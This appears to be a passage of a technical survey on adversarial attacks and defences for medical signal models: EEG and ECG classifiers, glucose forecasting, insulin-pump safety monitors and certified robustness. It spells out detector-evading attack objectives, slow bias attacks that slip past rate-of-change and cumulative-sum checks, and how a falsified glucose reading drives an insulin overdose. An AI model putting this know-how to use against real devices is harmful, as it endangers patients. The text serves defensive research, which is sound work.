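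Detectors can also use the classifier's internal activations, the numbers that its layers produce for a signal. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these numbers lie from the average for the nearest class, allowing for their normal spread. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) compares the distances r₁ to r_k from a signal to its k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

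A detector can calculate a signal's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the distances to its neighbours. With neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID is 1.7, but with neighbours at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, it is 26. This is useful if an attacked signal tends to sit away from the clean ones, with many neighbours at nearly the same distance. A detector can also switch off random units in the network (dropout), repeat the prediction many times and measure how much the answers vary.

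### Detecting attacks on brain signals

*Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Xiaoqing Chen and Dongrui Wu (2022), was by their account the first study of attack detection for these interfaces. They tested the three activation-based scores on two tasks: recognising which of four movements a person was imagining, using data from nine people, and recognising the brain's response to good or bad feedback, using data from 16. In each round, they trained the classifier on other people's data and tested it on someone new. The attacks could change each sample by up to 0.1 standard deviations, twice the largest change allowed in the ABAT tests.

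A simple classifier, trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked trials, turned each score into a detector. The table gives the detector's AUROC, where guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over both tasks and three networks, calculated from the published results. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to a signal that causes an error.

| Attack in the test | Attack used to train the detector | Dropout uncertainty | LID | Mahalanobis distance |
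|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| PGD | PGD | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| PGD | FGSM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Carlini–Wagner | FGSM | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| FGSM on a substitute model | FGSM on a substitute model | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| FGSM on a substitute model | FGSM on the target | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Detectors trained on FGSM worked just as well on PGD, which was not in their training data. Against Carlini–Wagner, the uncertainty detector did worse than chance. This is probably because training on FGSM led it to flag high-confidence predictions, whereas Carlini–Wagner stops near the decision boundary, where the network's confidence is low.

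Chen and Wu conclude that different types of attack leave different traces. The size of the change may matter as much as the type of attack, because the Carlini–Wagner changes were about eight to nineteen times smaller in ℓ2 size than those of FGSM. Testing PGD at a much smaller budget would separate the effect of size from that of type.

The transfer attacks were the hardest to detect, but the comparison is uneven because the white-box tests included only attacks that had fooled the classifier. The transfer tests also included failed attacks, which may have left weaker traces.

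All these tests also excluded clean trials that the classifier got wrong. On imagined movements, it misclassified about 55% of clean trials, so the tests covered fewer than half of the clean signals the detector would receive in use. The excluded trials are probably more unusual, and false alarms could be more common among them.

Chen and Wu suggest that a classifier does not need to withstand strong white-box attacks, because detectors recognise them easily. But their attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and did not try to lower the detector's score.

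### Detecting the attack, then choosing another model

Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *ReLATE+*, use detection to decide which classifier to run. Their system works on a whole batch of recordings in three stages:

1. Two detectors, trained only on clean data, look for unusual patterns in the signal's frequencies (Fourier transform) and in short stretches of it (wavelet transform). The system takes the larger of the two shares of recordings that they flag. Below 13%, it treats the batch as clean; above 87%, as fully attacked; and in between, as partly attacked.
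2. For an attacked batch, a classifier assigns the attack to one of two groups. One contains FGSM, PGD-like methods and their relatives, and the other contains attacks that search for a small change or follow the decision boundary.
3. The system finds the most similar dataset in its library, takes the three network designs that best resisted such attacks there, trains them on the new data and keeps the best.

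Kocal and colleagues used six public datasets of gestures and other movements, none of them medical, and treated each in turn as the new dataset. The first stage correctly labelled 40 of 42 fully attacked batches, and the second identified the group with 89% accuracy. Both first-stage errors involved DeepFool, an attack that makes very small changes. The first stage flagged only 54% of the attacked recordings in one dataset and 16% in another.

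The system's success on the BasicMotions dataset is misleading, because the Fourier detector flagged every clean recording and the system would therefore call any batch from that dataset attacked. On the other five datasets, the larger of the two false-positive rates ranged from 4% to 12%. The 13% threshold is just above that range, and Kocal and colleagues chose it using validation data from the same collection. The false-positive rate on a new hospital's recordings could easily exceed it.

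Every attack was new to the first stage, which was trained without any. The second stage was trained on all seven attack types, so its accuracy on an unfamiliar type is unknown. Smaller changes were also harder to detect. When the budget fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the wavelet detector's detection rate for FGSM dropped from 93% to 44%. SAP could be even harder to detect, since it avoids the abrupt changes that this detector relies on.

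A system that decides by batch can miss an attack on a single patient. If someone alters one patient's ECG in a batch of 100, the share of flagged recordings barely changes and the system treats the batch as clean. Choosing another model also gives limited protection. When every recording in a batch was attacked, the attack success rate against the selected networks was still 24% on one dataset and 43% on another.

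### Training a glucose detector on the patients who are hardest to attack

Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) began *Learning from the Good Ones* with the observation that attacks work better on some patients than on others. In their earlier glucose attack, the success rate after meals ranged from 44% to 98%. Data from a patient whose glucose often runs high is also less useful for teaching a detector to recognise suspicious readings, because a false high reading resembles many of the patient's genuine ones.

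Their remedy is to train the detector only on patients who resist attack. They first simulate the attack on everyone, then score the risk at each time t:

R(t) = S · (clean forecast − attacked forecast)².

The weight S is 64 if the attack makes dangerously low glucose look high, 32 if it makes normal glucose look high, and 2 if it makes normal glucose look low. Moving a forecast from a normal 90 to a high 210 mg/dL therefore scores 32 × 120² = 460,800. The researchers chose these weights without advice from diabetes specialists. They then grouped patients whose scores followed similar patterns over time, and three of the 12 people in OhioT1DM made up the less vulnerable groups.

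Recall is the share of attacked readings that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. Training on three of the 12 patients instead of all of them raised the nearest-neighbour detector's recall by 27.5% but lowered its precision by 5%. For the one-class SVM, recall rose by 16.8% and precision by 7.5%. These changes are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 counts as 10%. MAD-GAN caught every attacked reading with either training set.

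ROAST (2026), the successor, extends the method to mortality prediction on MIMIC and to sepsis prediction. It replaces the hand-picked weights with weights from a regression and measures the change in the reading rather than the change in the forecast. It also adds attacked readings from the less vulnerable patients to the training data. These widen the boundary slightly, because training on only those patients' clean readings can make it too tight and cause false alarms.

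Elnawawy and colleagues report average recall gains of 16.2% under attacks from the URET search tool and 3.93% under FGSM. The URET average covers nine combinations of dataset and detector. Recall rose 89.8% for one of them, the one-class SVM on MIMIC, and about 7% on average for the other eight.

That exceptional result came from an unusually easy detection problem. The attack on MIMIC set pacemaker rates to between 150 and 200 beats a minute, but the highest genuine rate in the data was 130. A rule that flagged anything above 130 would have caught every attacked value with no false alarms on those data.

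Against PGD, ROAST lowered average recall across all datasets and five detectors to 0.62, from 0.65 when the detectors trained on attacked and clean readings from all patients. Under FGSM, the nearest-neighbour detector's precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so about six in ten of its alarms were false. The other two detectors in that comparison kept their precision.

ROAST's average recall fell only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.71, when the attack in the test differed from the one used to group the patients. But the grouping depends only on how far an attack moves the readings, because the regression weight is the same for every patient in a dataset. FGSM moves each glucose reading by 20 mg/dL unless a plausibility limit applies, so it isn't clear what a grouping based on FGSM captures.

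The selection could also be unfair to the patients who are easiest to attack, because the detector never trains on them. Recall for these patients was 0.71, compared with 0.65 under ordinary training and 0.72 for the less vulnerable patients. But recall does not count false alarms, and Elnawawy and colleagues attribute the loss of precision on glucose to extra false alarms on clean readings from the excluded patients, who already have more genuine highs and lows.

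Training the detectors took 88.3% less time on average, not counting the time needed to simulate attacks. On OhioT1DM, the simulations took about 25 minutes per patient, or five hours for all 12, while the smaller training set shortened MAD-GAN's training by only 22 minutes. MAD-GAN would need about 14 rounds of retraining on that dataset before the time saved exceeded the time spent on simulations.

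### An attacker who also tries to avoid the alarm

ROAST's threat model assumes that the attacker does not know about the detector and tries only to mislead the forecast. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could lower recall, and they leave attacks on both parts of the system to future work. Such an attacker would look for the change δ that solves

minimise (f(x + δ) − g)² + λ · max(0, D(x + δ) − τ), with x + δ in the plausible range.

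The false forecast the attacker wants, such as 250 mg/dL, is g. The left-hand term pulls the forecast towards g. The right-hand term penalises a suspicion score above the alarm threshold and is zero below it, so the attacker gains nothing by lowering the score further. If no solution avoids the alarm, the attacker can raise λ or settle for a less extreme forecast. To attack a classifier, the attacker replaces the left-hand term with −L(f(x + δ), y).

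The attacker can get gradients for this search from Deep SVDD, the autoencoder and MAD-GAN's discriminator. The distance to stored readings also provides a gradient, since it falls as the false reading moves towards them. For a patient whose glucose often reaches 190 mg/dL, the attacker could choose false readings near 190 instead of 400.

Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, tested an attack of this type on six time-series datasets, none of them medical. They first trained a network to recognise attacked signals. Whenever its accuracy exceeded 90%, they made the attack 20% weaker and trained the network further, so that it learned to spot smaller changes. The attacker then used this finished detector in every step:

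xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ [ L(f(xₖ), y) − α · log D(xₖ) ]).

D is now the detector's estimate of the probability that someone has attacked the signal, α is the weight the attacker gives to that estimate, and η is the step size. The table gives average errors over the six datasets and four types of network. Each error is 1 minus the F1 score, so higher values are better for the attacker. The harmonic version combines the two losses using their harmonic mean instead of a weighted sum.

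| Attack | Classifier's error | Detector's error |
|---|---|---|
| Many-step FGSM that ignores the detector | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| An earlier attack that smooths its changes | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Detector-aware, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Detector-aware, harmonic | 0.819 | 0.800 |

The harmonic version made the detector wrong most of the time, while the classifier's error fell only from 0.861 to 0.819. The results favour the attacker somewhat, because Sokerin and colleagues report the best settings and stopping point for each attack and use the same detector to guide the attack and to score it. The many-step FGSM also has no fixed limit on the total change, so the figures don't measure robustness to changes of a given size.

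The method worked poorly with SimBA, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. Hiding the detector from attackers may therefore give some protection, although an attacker could train a substitute detector and hope that attacks that fool it also fool the real one.

This is consistent with work on images, where Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in 2017. Dropout uncertainty, one of the scores in the EEG study, was among the methods that best resisted their attacks. Repeating the EEG and ROAST tests with a joint objective would take little new code. Until someone does, the reported detection rates apply only to attackers who don't know about the detector.

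### Checking one signal against another

A detector that compares two sensors is harder to evade. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a partly synthetic benchmark of attacks on patient monitors, includes such a check alongside six general-purpose detectors. The check compares the heart rate in the ECG with the pulse rate from a light sensor on the skin, tests whether a pulse follows each heartbeat within 80 to 600 milliseconds, and measures how much that delay varies.

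An attacker who controls only the ECG cannot hide an added or deleted heartbeat from this check. The check would do little against SAP, which changes the shape of the trace and can leave the timing of the beats unchanged.

A detector can also compare a recording with the same patient's earlier ones. *Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (2025) does this with ECGs from 54 people during seven activities. Its networks found short manipulated stretches with high accuracy, though the results were sensitive to the training settings. Such a comparison should help against an attacker who splices in another person's ECG, but it may miss a small evasion attack, which preserves most of the patient's own pattern.

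### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a detector flags a share r of attacked readings and a share q of clean ones, and an attacker alters a share p of all readings. The share of alarms that are real is

p · r / [ p · r + (1 − p) · q ].

Suppose a detector for altered glucose readings has a recall of 0.71, as in ROAST, and a false-positive rate of 1%, or about three false alarms a day at 288 readings a day. If an attacker alters one reading in 10,000, which is about one every five weeks, the detector has a 71% chance of catching that reading and raises about 100 false alarms in the same period. Only about 0.7% of its alarms are therefore real.

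For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.0071%, or one false alarm every seven weeks. Higher recall would not fix this, since even a detector that caught every attack would be right in only 1% of its alarms. Precision in a published test is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, for example, uses an attack rate chosen by its designers.

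A 1% false-alarm rate is also too low for ROAST, whose recall of 0.71 came with much looser thresholds. For several of its detectors, Elnawawy and colleagues set the threshold at the median score in the training data, so half of those data count as suspicious. If there are equal numbers of clean and attacked readings, a detector that flags 71% of the attacked half must also flag 29% of the clean half. At that rate, a patient would get 84 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 4,000 would be real. The researchers fixed these settings to compare training methods fairly, but a manufacturer would choose a stricter threshold and accept lower recall.

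Requiring several suspicious readings in a row would cut false alarms caused by isolated sensor errors. It would help less with genuine highs, which can last for hours and produce a run of suspicious readings. Patients most need a correct dose during these highs, so discarding flagged readings could delay treatment. A safer response is to ask for a finger-stick test, which checks the glucose level without relying on the sensor or its wireless link. At a false-positive rate of 1%, false alarms would lead to about three extra tests a day.

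## What protects a model that controls a device, such as an insulin pump?

A safety monitor between the controller and the pump can stop most dangerous doses that a tampered controller outputs, at least in simulators. It gives much less protection when the attacker falsifies the glucose readings, because the monitor relies on them too.

### How one false reading becomes an overdose

An automated insulin system, also called an artificial pancreas, repeats a loop about every five minutes. A sensor measures glucose, software predicts future glucose and calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it. The insulin then lowers the patient's glucose over the next few hours. An ECG classifier's error on one recording doesn't affect the next recording, but a dosing error changes the patient's glucose and therefore the readings used to calculate later doses.

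The control loop also helps the defender, because the patient's state limits which readings are plausible. Glucose changes gradually, and recent insulin should push it down. A reading of 150 mg/dL is ordinary on its own, but suspicious if the reading five minutes earlier was 90.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 90 mg/dL and an attacker makes the sensor report 150. The target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50. The system calculates a dose of

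(150 − 110) / 50 = 0.8 units.

True glucose then falls by 0.8 × 50 = 40 mg/dL, from 90 towards a dangerously low 50. With the correct reading, the system would have given no correction, because 90 is already below the target.

A cap of 0.3 units per cycle would limit the fall from the first dose to 15 mg/dL, leaving the patient at 75. But if the sensor keeps reporting 150, the pump delivers another 0.3 units every five minutes. Many controllers therefore subtract the insulin on board, meaning insulin still active from earlier doses. The first three doses would then be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 units, so the patient still receives 0.8 units, spread over ten minutes. Once that insulin wears off, a reading of 150 would trigger more. A cap on the total insulin on board would protect the patient for longer, but it would also slow the treatment of genuine highs.

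A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the one before. If it allows a rise of up to 3 mg/dL in five minutes, it flags a jump from 90 to 150. An attacker who adds 2 mg/dL at each reading passes the check and reaches 150 after 30 readings, or two and a half hours. A limit this strict is also practical only when the patient is fasting, since glucose often rises by more than 5 mg/dL in five minutes after a meal.

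A small bias in the sensor reading can add up to a large insulin error. Suppose true glucose starts at the target of 110, the attacker makes the sensor report 111 every time, and the controller ignores insulin on board. The controller gives an extra (111 − 110) / 50 = 0.02 units each cycle, far below any cap. After four hours, or 48 cycles, the patient has received 48 × 0.02 = 0.96 units too much, enough to lower glucose to about 62. The rate-of-change check doesn't catch the attack because the reported value stays at 111.

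Adding 1 mg/dL to each true reading would do almost no harm, because the reported value would still fall with the true one and the controller would stop giving insulin. The damage comes from hiding the insulin's effect, so a good defence compares each reading with both the previous reading and the level expected from the insulin delivered.

### An attack on the glucose forecast

In their 2024 study, Elnawawy and colleagues attacked the forecasting step of this loop. In place of a commercial app, they used a published recurrent neural network (LSTM) that forecasts glucose from sensor readings, insulin doses, meals and other records. They used one model for each of the six people in the 2020 release of OhioT1DM, with about 10,000 training samples and 2,500 test samples per person, and one model for all six together.

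The attacker could change only the sensor readings and did not know the model's structure or parameters. The URET search tool ranked plausible false readings by the model's loss.

Before the attack, the models' root mean square error (typical forecast error) averaged about 18.3 mg/dL. The attack raised every model's error, and raised it more when false readings had to be at least 180 mg/dL, the after-meal minimum, than when they had to be at least 125, the fasting minimum. When a patient's glucose was low, the after-meal attack made the model predict a high in 28% to 100% of cases, depending on the patient. These differences between patients later led to the risk profiles in ROAST. A forecast above 180 for someone below 80 is off by more than 100 mg/dL. With the figures in the example above, the controller would give a patient whose glucose is already low at least 1.4 units of insulin.

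However, Elnawawy and colleagues studied only the attacks' effect on the forecast. They did not use a controller to calculate doses or a simulated patient to receive them, and they tested no defence. Their search limited how high a false reading could be but not how quickly readings could change, so a rate-of-change check might have caught many of these attacks when they began.

### Clinical rules between the controller and the pump

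A safety monitor checks each command before the pump carries it out. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, built one that combines clinical rules with limits learned for each patient. It tracks glucose, insulin on board and how fast each is changing. Twelve rules define which commands are unsafe in which situation, for example:

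- If glucose is below the target and falling, and insulin on board is rising and above a limit β, the controller must not increase insulin.
- If glucose is above the target and rising, and insulin on board is falling and below another limit, the controller must not decrease insulin.
- If glucose is below a minimum, the controller must stop insulin.

To learn the limits, the researchers injected faults into simulated controllers and collected the runs that led to dangerous glucose levels. They then fitted each limit by minimising the average of

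loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)),

where r is the margin by which a dangerous run crosses the limit. The loss rises steeply when r is negative, because the rule would then miss the danger. It rises slowly when r is large, which means that the limit is looser than it needs to be. Personal limits made a big difference. In three patients, limits learned from other people missed 21% to 28% of the dangerous samples, compared with at most 2% for the patient's own.

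The tests used two simulators with ten virtual patients each. One ran OpenAPS, open-source control software that people with diabetes use. The tests introduced faults that froze or shifted the controller's glucose value, or forced the insulin rate to zero or its maximum. Without a monitor, 34% of the OpenAPS runs became hazardous, even though the software has its own dose limit and adjusts itself. Faults that maximised the insulin rate or the glucose value did the most damage, because the extra insulin kept working after the fault ended.

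On average, the monitor raised the alarm about two hours before the hazard. It prevented 54% of hazards, and its false alarms caused eight new ones. A neural network with the same corrective doses prevented 39% and caused 177 new ones. Simple guideline rules, including limits of a 3 mg/dL rise and a 5 mg/dL fall in five minutes, flagged 99% of the harmless samples on the second simulator. This may be because that simulator includes sensor noise.

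Zhou and colleagues assume that the monitor receives correct glucose readings. In the example, if an attacker changed the reading from 90 to 150 inside the controller, the monitor would still receive 90 from the sensor and would protect the patient. If the attacker changed the reading on the wireless link, the monitor would also receive 150 and could let the dose through. It could also cause an overdose, because this version of the monitor ordered the maximum dose when it predicted that glucose would go too high. A false high reading could therefore make it override a controller that had correctly stopped the insulin.

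### Do the rules make a learned monitor harder to fool?

A monitor that uses a neural network can itself be the target of an evasion attack. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested whether clinical rules help. They trained an LSTM and a simpler network without memory to label commands as safe or unsafe, then trained both again with an extra term:

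loss = usual loss + w · |network's answer − rules' answer|.

The rules output 1 if any of them marks the command as unsafe and 0 otherwise, and w sets how much the rules count. The rules guide the network during training but do not constrain it afterwards.

The tests added random noise of 0.1 to 1 standard deviations to the sensor readings. They also used FGSM with ε between 0.01 and 0.2 on both the readings and the insulin commands. In one case, FGSM changed a prediction from "unsafe" with 93% confidence to "safe" with almost 100% confidence.

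The researchers measured robustness error, the share of samples for which the network changed its answer. Adding the rules reduced this error on average by up to 22.2% under noise and 54.2% under white-box FGSM. In a transfer attack from a substitute network, the rules reduced it by more than 90%. The rules probably help because a rule's answer changes only when a value crosses a limit, so a network that imitates them should react less to small changes away from those limits.

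On unaltered data, the rules raised the simpler network's F1 score from 0.89 to 0.91 on one simulator and from 0.71 to 0.82 on the other, but lowered the LSTM's from 0.93 to 0.86 and from 0.95 to 0.90. The robustness gain is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues did not test against PGD.

### KnowSafe: planning a way back to safe glucose

The 2021 monitor corrected unsafe commands with fixed doses. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, replaced these with a plan for each situation:

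1. Two networks forecast the patient's state, one for the next 30 minutes and one for the next two hours. Training penalises forecasts that change faster than is realistic.
2. If forecast glucose leaves the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL, a search algorithm plans a route back to the target range. It limits how fast glucose and insulin on board may change along the way.
3. Another network turns the route into a series of doses. Its training penalises doses that break the clinical rules.

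They replayed 6,545 simulations in which a fault in the controller had led to dangerous glucose, each time with a different safety system.

| Safety system | Hazards prevented | Simulations with glucose below 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| KnowSafe | 92.8% | 0 |
| One network that replaces the controller's doses | 85.4% | 39 |
| Forecasting and planning without clinical rules | 52.7% | 66 |
| Clinical rules alone | 50.9% | 370 |
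| Physiological model that looks one step ahead | 21.1% | 716 |

Combining rules and learning worked much better than using either alone. The single network in the second row came close, but it also intervened in 96.9% of the simulations that needed no help and caused new hazards in 21.3% of them. KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% of those simulations and caused no new hazards. However, the training and test runs used the same types of fault, so the table gives little evidence of how KnowSafe would handle an unfamiliar one.

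### An attacker who avoids KnowSafe's alarm

Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows KnowSafe's architecture and parameters and pauses the attack whenever continuing would set off the alarm. With KnowSafe, glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL in every simulation. The same strategy pushed glucose out of that range in 2,958 simulations with the system that lacked clinical rules, and in 5,026 with the physiological model.

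This attack is adaptive but mild, because the attacker only decides when to apply a fault from a fixed list. A stronger attacker would use the networks' gradients to search for the changes that do the most harm while keeping the forecast in range. The test also assumed that KnowSafe received correct sensor readings.

For false sensor readings, the researchers added a detector that accumulates the difference between each reading xₜ and its forecast x̂ₜ:

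Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |xₜ − x̂ₜ| − b).

The forecast comes from earlier readings and insulin doses, and b is the allowance for ordinary error. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose b is 3 mg/dL, τ is 15 and the forecast is 90. A false reading of 150 takes S from 0 to 57 and triggers the alarm at once. If every reading is only 2 mg/dL above its forecast, S stays at zero however long the attack lasts.

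The tests included a surge attack, designed to do as much damage as possible quickly, and a bias attack, which makes small changes over a long time. The surge could last only a few cycles without being detected, and the bias changed the doses too little to cause a hazard. Zhou and colleagues do not state whether the attacker knew τ and b. The surge was limited to avoid detection, which suggests the attacker had some knowledge of them, but the paper does not give the size of either attack or describe a search for the most harmful attack that would go undetected.

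Such a search could succeed because the forecast relies partly on earlier readings, which may already be false. An attacker who knew b could raise the readings slowly, which would raise the forecast too. The insulin doses in the forecast would make this harder, because they lower the expected glucose and make a steady high reading stand out.

KnowSafe also has to keep treating the patient after it detects false readings. In a further test, it estimated glucose from the last trusted readings while the patient ignored the alerts. The share of hazards prevented fell from 92.8% to 88.7%, and the share of simulations with glucose below 70 rose from 0.7% to 3.5%. The second change matters more because low glucose is a more urgent danger than high glucose.

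### What was tested outside a simulator

All the figures for prevented hazards come from simulated patients. Each run covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise, so the results leave out the times when glucose changes fastest and a false reading is hardest to recognise.

Zhou and colleagues did not test KnowSafe's interventions on people because of the risk. They used real patients' data only to test its glucose forecasts, which had an average error of 6.35 mg/dL on clinical trial records and 7.69 mg/dL on records from OpenAPS users. They also ran KnowSafe on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that can run this kind of control software. Even while correcting doses, it added only about 25 milliseconds to a calculation that normally takes over four seconds, so it would be fast enough for a system that acts every five minutes. No test involved an attack on a working pump.

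A brain stimulator that responds to the activity it records forms a similar loop, but it may need to act within milliseconds, and its safe range is harder to define than a glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. Zhou and colleagues limit their method to systems with a clearly defined safe range and enough time between decisions, so it may not work for such a device.

### Hiding a warning by reordering heartbeats

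A monitor that adjusts itself to feedback has a weakness similar to a controller's, because earlier inputs affect its later decisions. *ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026) exploited this in an ECG monitor by changing only the order in which genuine heartbeats reached it.

The monitor uses conformal prediction, which lists every plausible class for a heartbeat instead of only the most likely one. If the classifier gives a probability p that the beat is ventricular, meaning that it started abnormally in the lower chambers of the heart, the monitor includes that class when

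1 − p ≤ q.

The threshold q changes after a doctor confirms the diagnosis of an earlier beat. It rises by 0.072 if the monitor had failed to list a ventricular beat as ventricular, and falls by 0.008 if the monitor had listed the beat correctly. Between updates, q drifts slowly back towards its starting value of 0.92. On MIT-BIH, the monitor recovered 70% to 73% of the ventricular beats that the classifiers had missed.

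ConformalShift targets one of these recovered beats and reorders the 16 or 24 beats before it, moving each by at most four or eight places. The reordering is meant to make feedback that lowers q arrive before the target beat and feedback that raises q arrive after it.

In one recording, this lowered q from 0.959 to 0.880. The target beat's score (1 − p) was 0.906, which is above the new q, so the monitor no longer listed it as ventricular. Delaying one update of +0.072 and bringing forward one of −0.008 would lower q by 0.080, about the size of this drop, so a very small change in the order of updates can be enough.

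The attack hid four of six target beats from one classifier's monitor and six of ten from another's, on MIT-BIH recordings not used to design it. Random reordering succeeded in 4.4% and 12.0% of cases, respectively. On a second dataset, INCART, the attack hid five of 15 beats for each classifier. These samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the four-of-six result runs from 30% to 90%.

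The attacker also needs the classifier's scores and the confirmed diagnoses for the search. Someone attacking a live monitor would therefore have to hold back beats and predict what the doctors will decide. Attacking stored recordings would be easier.

Cleaning the waveforms cannot stop this attack because the waveforms are genuine. Even a perfect purifier would return the same beats in the same altered order. Adversarial training of the classifier does not help either, since the attack works without changing the classifier's answer for any beat.

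The only countermeasure with test results is a tighter limit on how far a beat can move. Reducing the limit from eight places to four cut the attack's successes from four of six to one on MIT-BIH, but only from five of 15 to four on INCART. Vashagh and Vashagh also suggest authenticating timestamps, rejecting old feedback and limiting sudden changes in the threshold, but they did not test them.

Authenticated timestamps seem the most promising, because the monitor could hold the beats briefly and put them back in order. An attacker could still remove beats or delay them beyond the holding time, but numbering the beats would reveal the gaps. Timestamps would also help an insulin pump reject old glucose readings that an attacker resends, which may look plausible because they are real.

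## Can the robustness of a signal classifier be proved?

Researchers can prove that changes to a signal below a certain size will not alter a classifier's answer, but that size is tiny. On a standard ten-second ECG, the most widely applicable method would cover changes of only a few microvolts per sample at a plausible noise level. No ECG paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report such a proof.

### What a certificate rules out

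A certificate for a single input x guarantees that the classifier gives every signal within a stated distance r of x the same answer as x. This includes signals that no attack has found, so knowing the defence doesn't help an attacker who stays within r. The attacker has to make a larger change or tamper with something the certificate doesn't cover. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

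A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test signals that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. The true robust accuracy is at least this high, because a proof can fail for a signal that is safe, and no higher than the accuracy under attack, because an attack can miss harmful changes.

Certified accuracy and measured robustness to attacks can differ widely. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), robustness to transfer attacks exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, partly because the attack figure excluded inputs the model misclassified even before the attack.

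### A majority vote over noisy copies

Some methods check exactly whether a harmful change exists, but in 2019 none could handle networks with more than about 100,000 activations. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used randomised smoothing, which doesn't require analysing the network. It makes many copies of the signal, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every sample in each copy, and returns the label that the classifier f gives most often. This works with any classifier (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026).

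Suppose f gives a noisy copy the label "normal" with probability p. An attacker's change δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by its ℓ2 size, ‖δ‖. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst possible f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. In that direction the noise follows an ordinary bell curve, so the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 gives 0, and 0.99 gives 2.33. After the shift, the probability of "normal" is still at least

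Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

"Normal" keeps its majority while this exceeds one half, which means

‖δ‖ < r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

No larger radius can be proved from p alone. If the probability of the runner-up class, p₂, is also known, the radius becomes (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), which can be larger when there are more than two classes.

More noise gives a larger radius only if f still classifies the noisy copies correctly, so developers train f on noisy data. Even with this training, more noise lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%.

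### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. The software uses this bound in the formula in place of p, or abstains if the bound is not above one half. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being invalid. A monitor that certified a new ECG every ten seconds for a day would issue 8,640 certificates, and on average up to about nine of them would be invalid.

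The number of copies also limits the radius. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n). With 1,000 copies, this bound is 0.993, so the radius cannot exceed 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about 3.8σ. A bound of 0.99 requires at least 688 copies, all with the same label.

Certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, which supports Jia and Liao's objection that smoothing is too slow for real-time monitoring. However, predicting a label without certifying it requires far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of unaltered images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

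An attacker can also exploit abstention. A change just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to even, so the software often gives no answer and a clinician has to read the recording.

### What the guarantee would cover on an ECG

With σ = 0.1 mV and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233 mV in the ℓ2 norm. A ten-second single-lead ECG at 500 samples a second has 5,000 samples, so changing every sample by the same amount gives an ℓ2 norm of √5,000, or about 71, times that amount. The certificate therefore covers an evenly spread change of up to 0.233 / 71 = 0.0033 mV, or 3.3 µV, per sample. The table compares this with larger changes.

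| Change to the recording | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|
| 0.0033 mV at every sample | 0.23 mV |
| 0.01 mV at every sample | 0.71 mV |
| 0.02 mV at every sample | 1.4 mV |
| ST segment raised by 0.1 mV for 80 milliseconds in each of ten heartbeats | 2.0 mV |
| Whole baseline shifted by 0.05 mV | 3.5 mV |

The baseline shift is medically harmless but 15 times the certified radius. For the radius to cover a change of 0.02 mV at every sample, the noise would need σ = 0.61 mV at the same p. The classifier could remove much of this noise with a 40 Hz low-pass filter, which keeps only 16% of the power of noise spread evenly up to 250 Hz. The remaining noise would still have a standard deviation of 0.24 mV, enough to hide a typical P wave.

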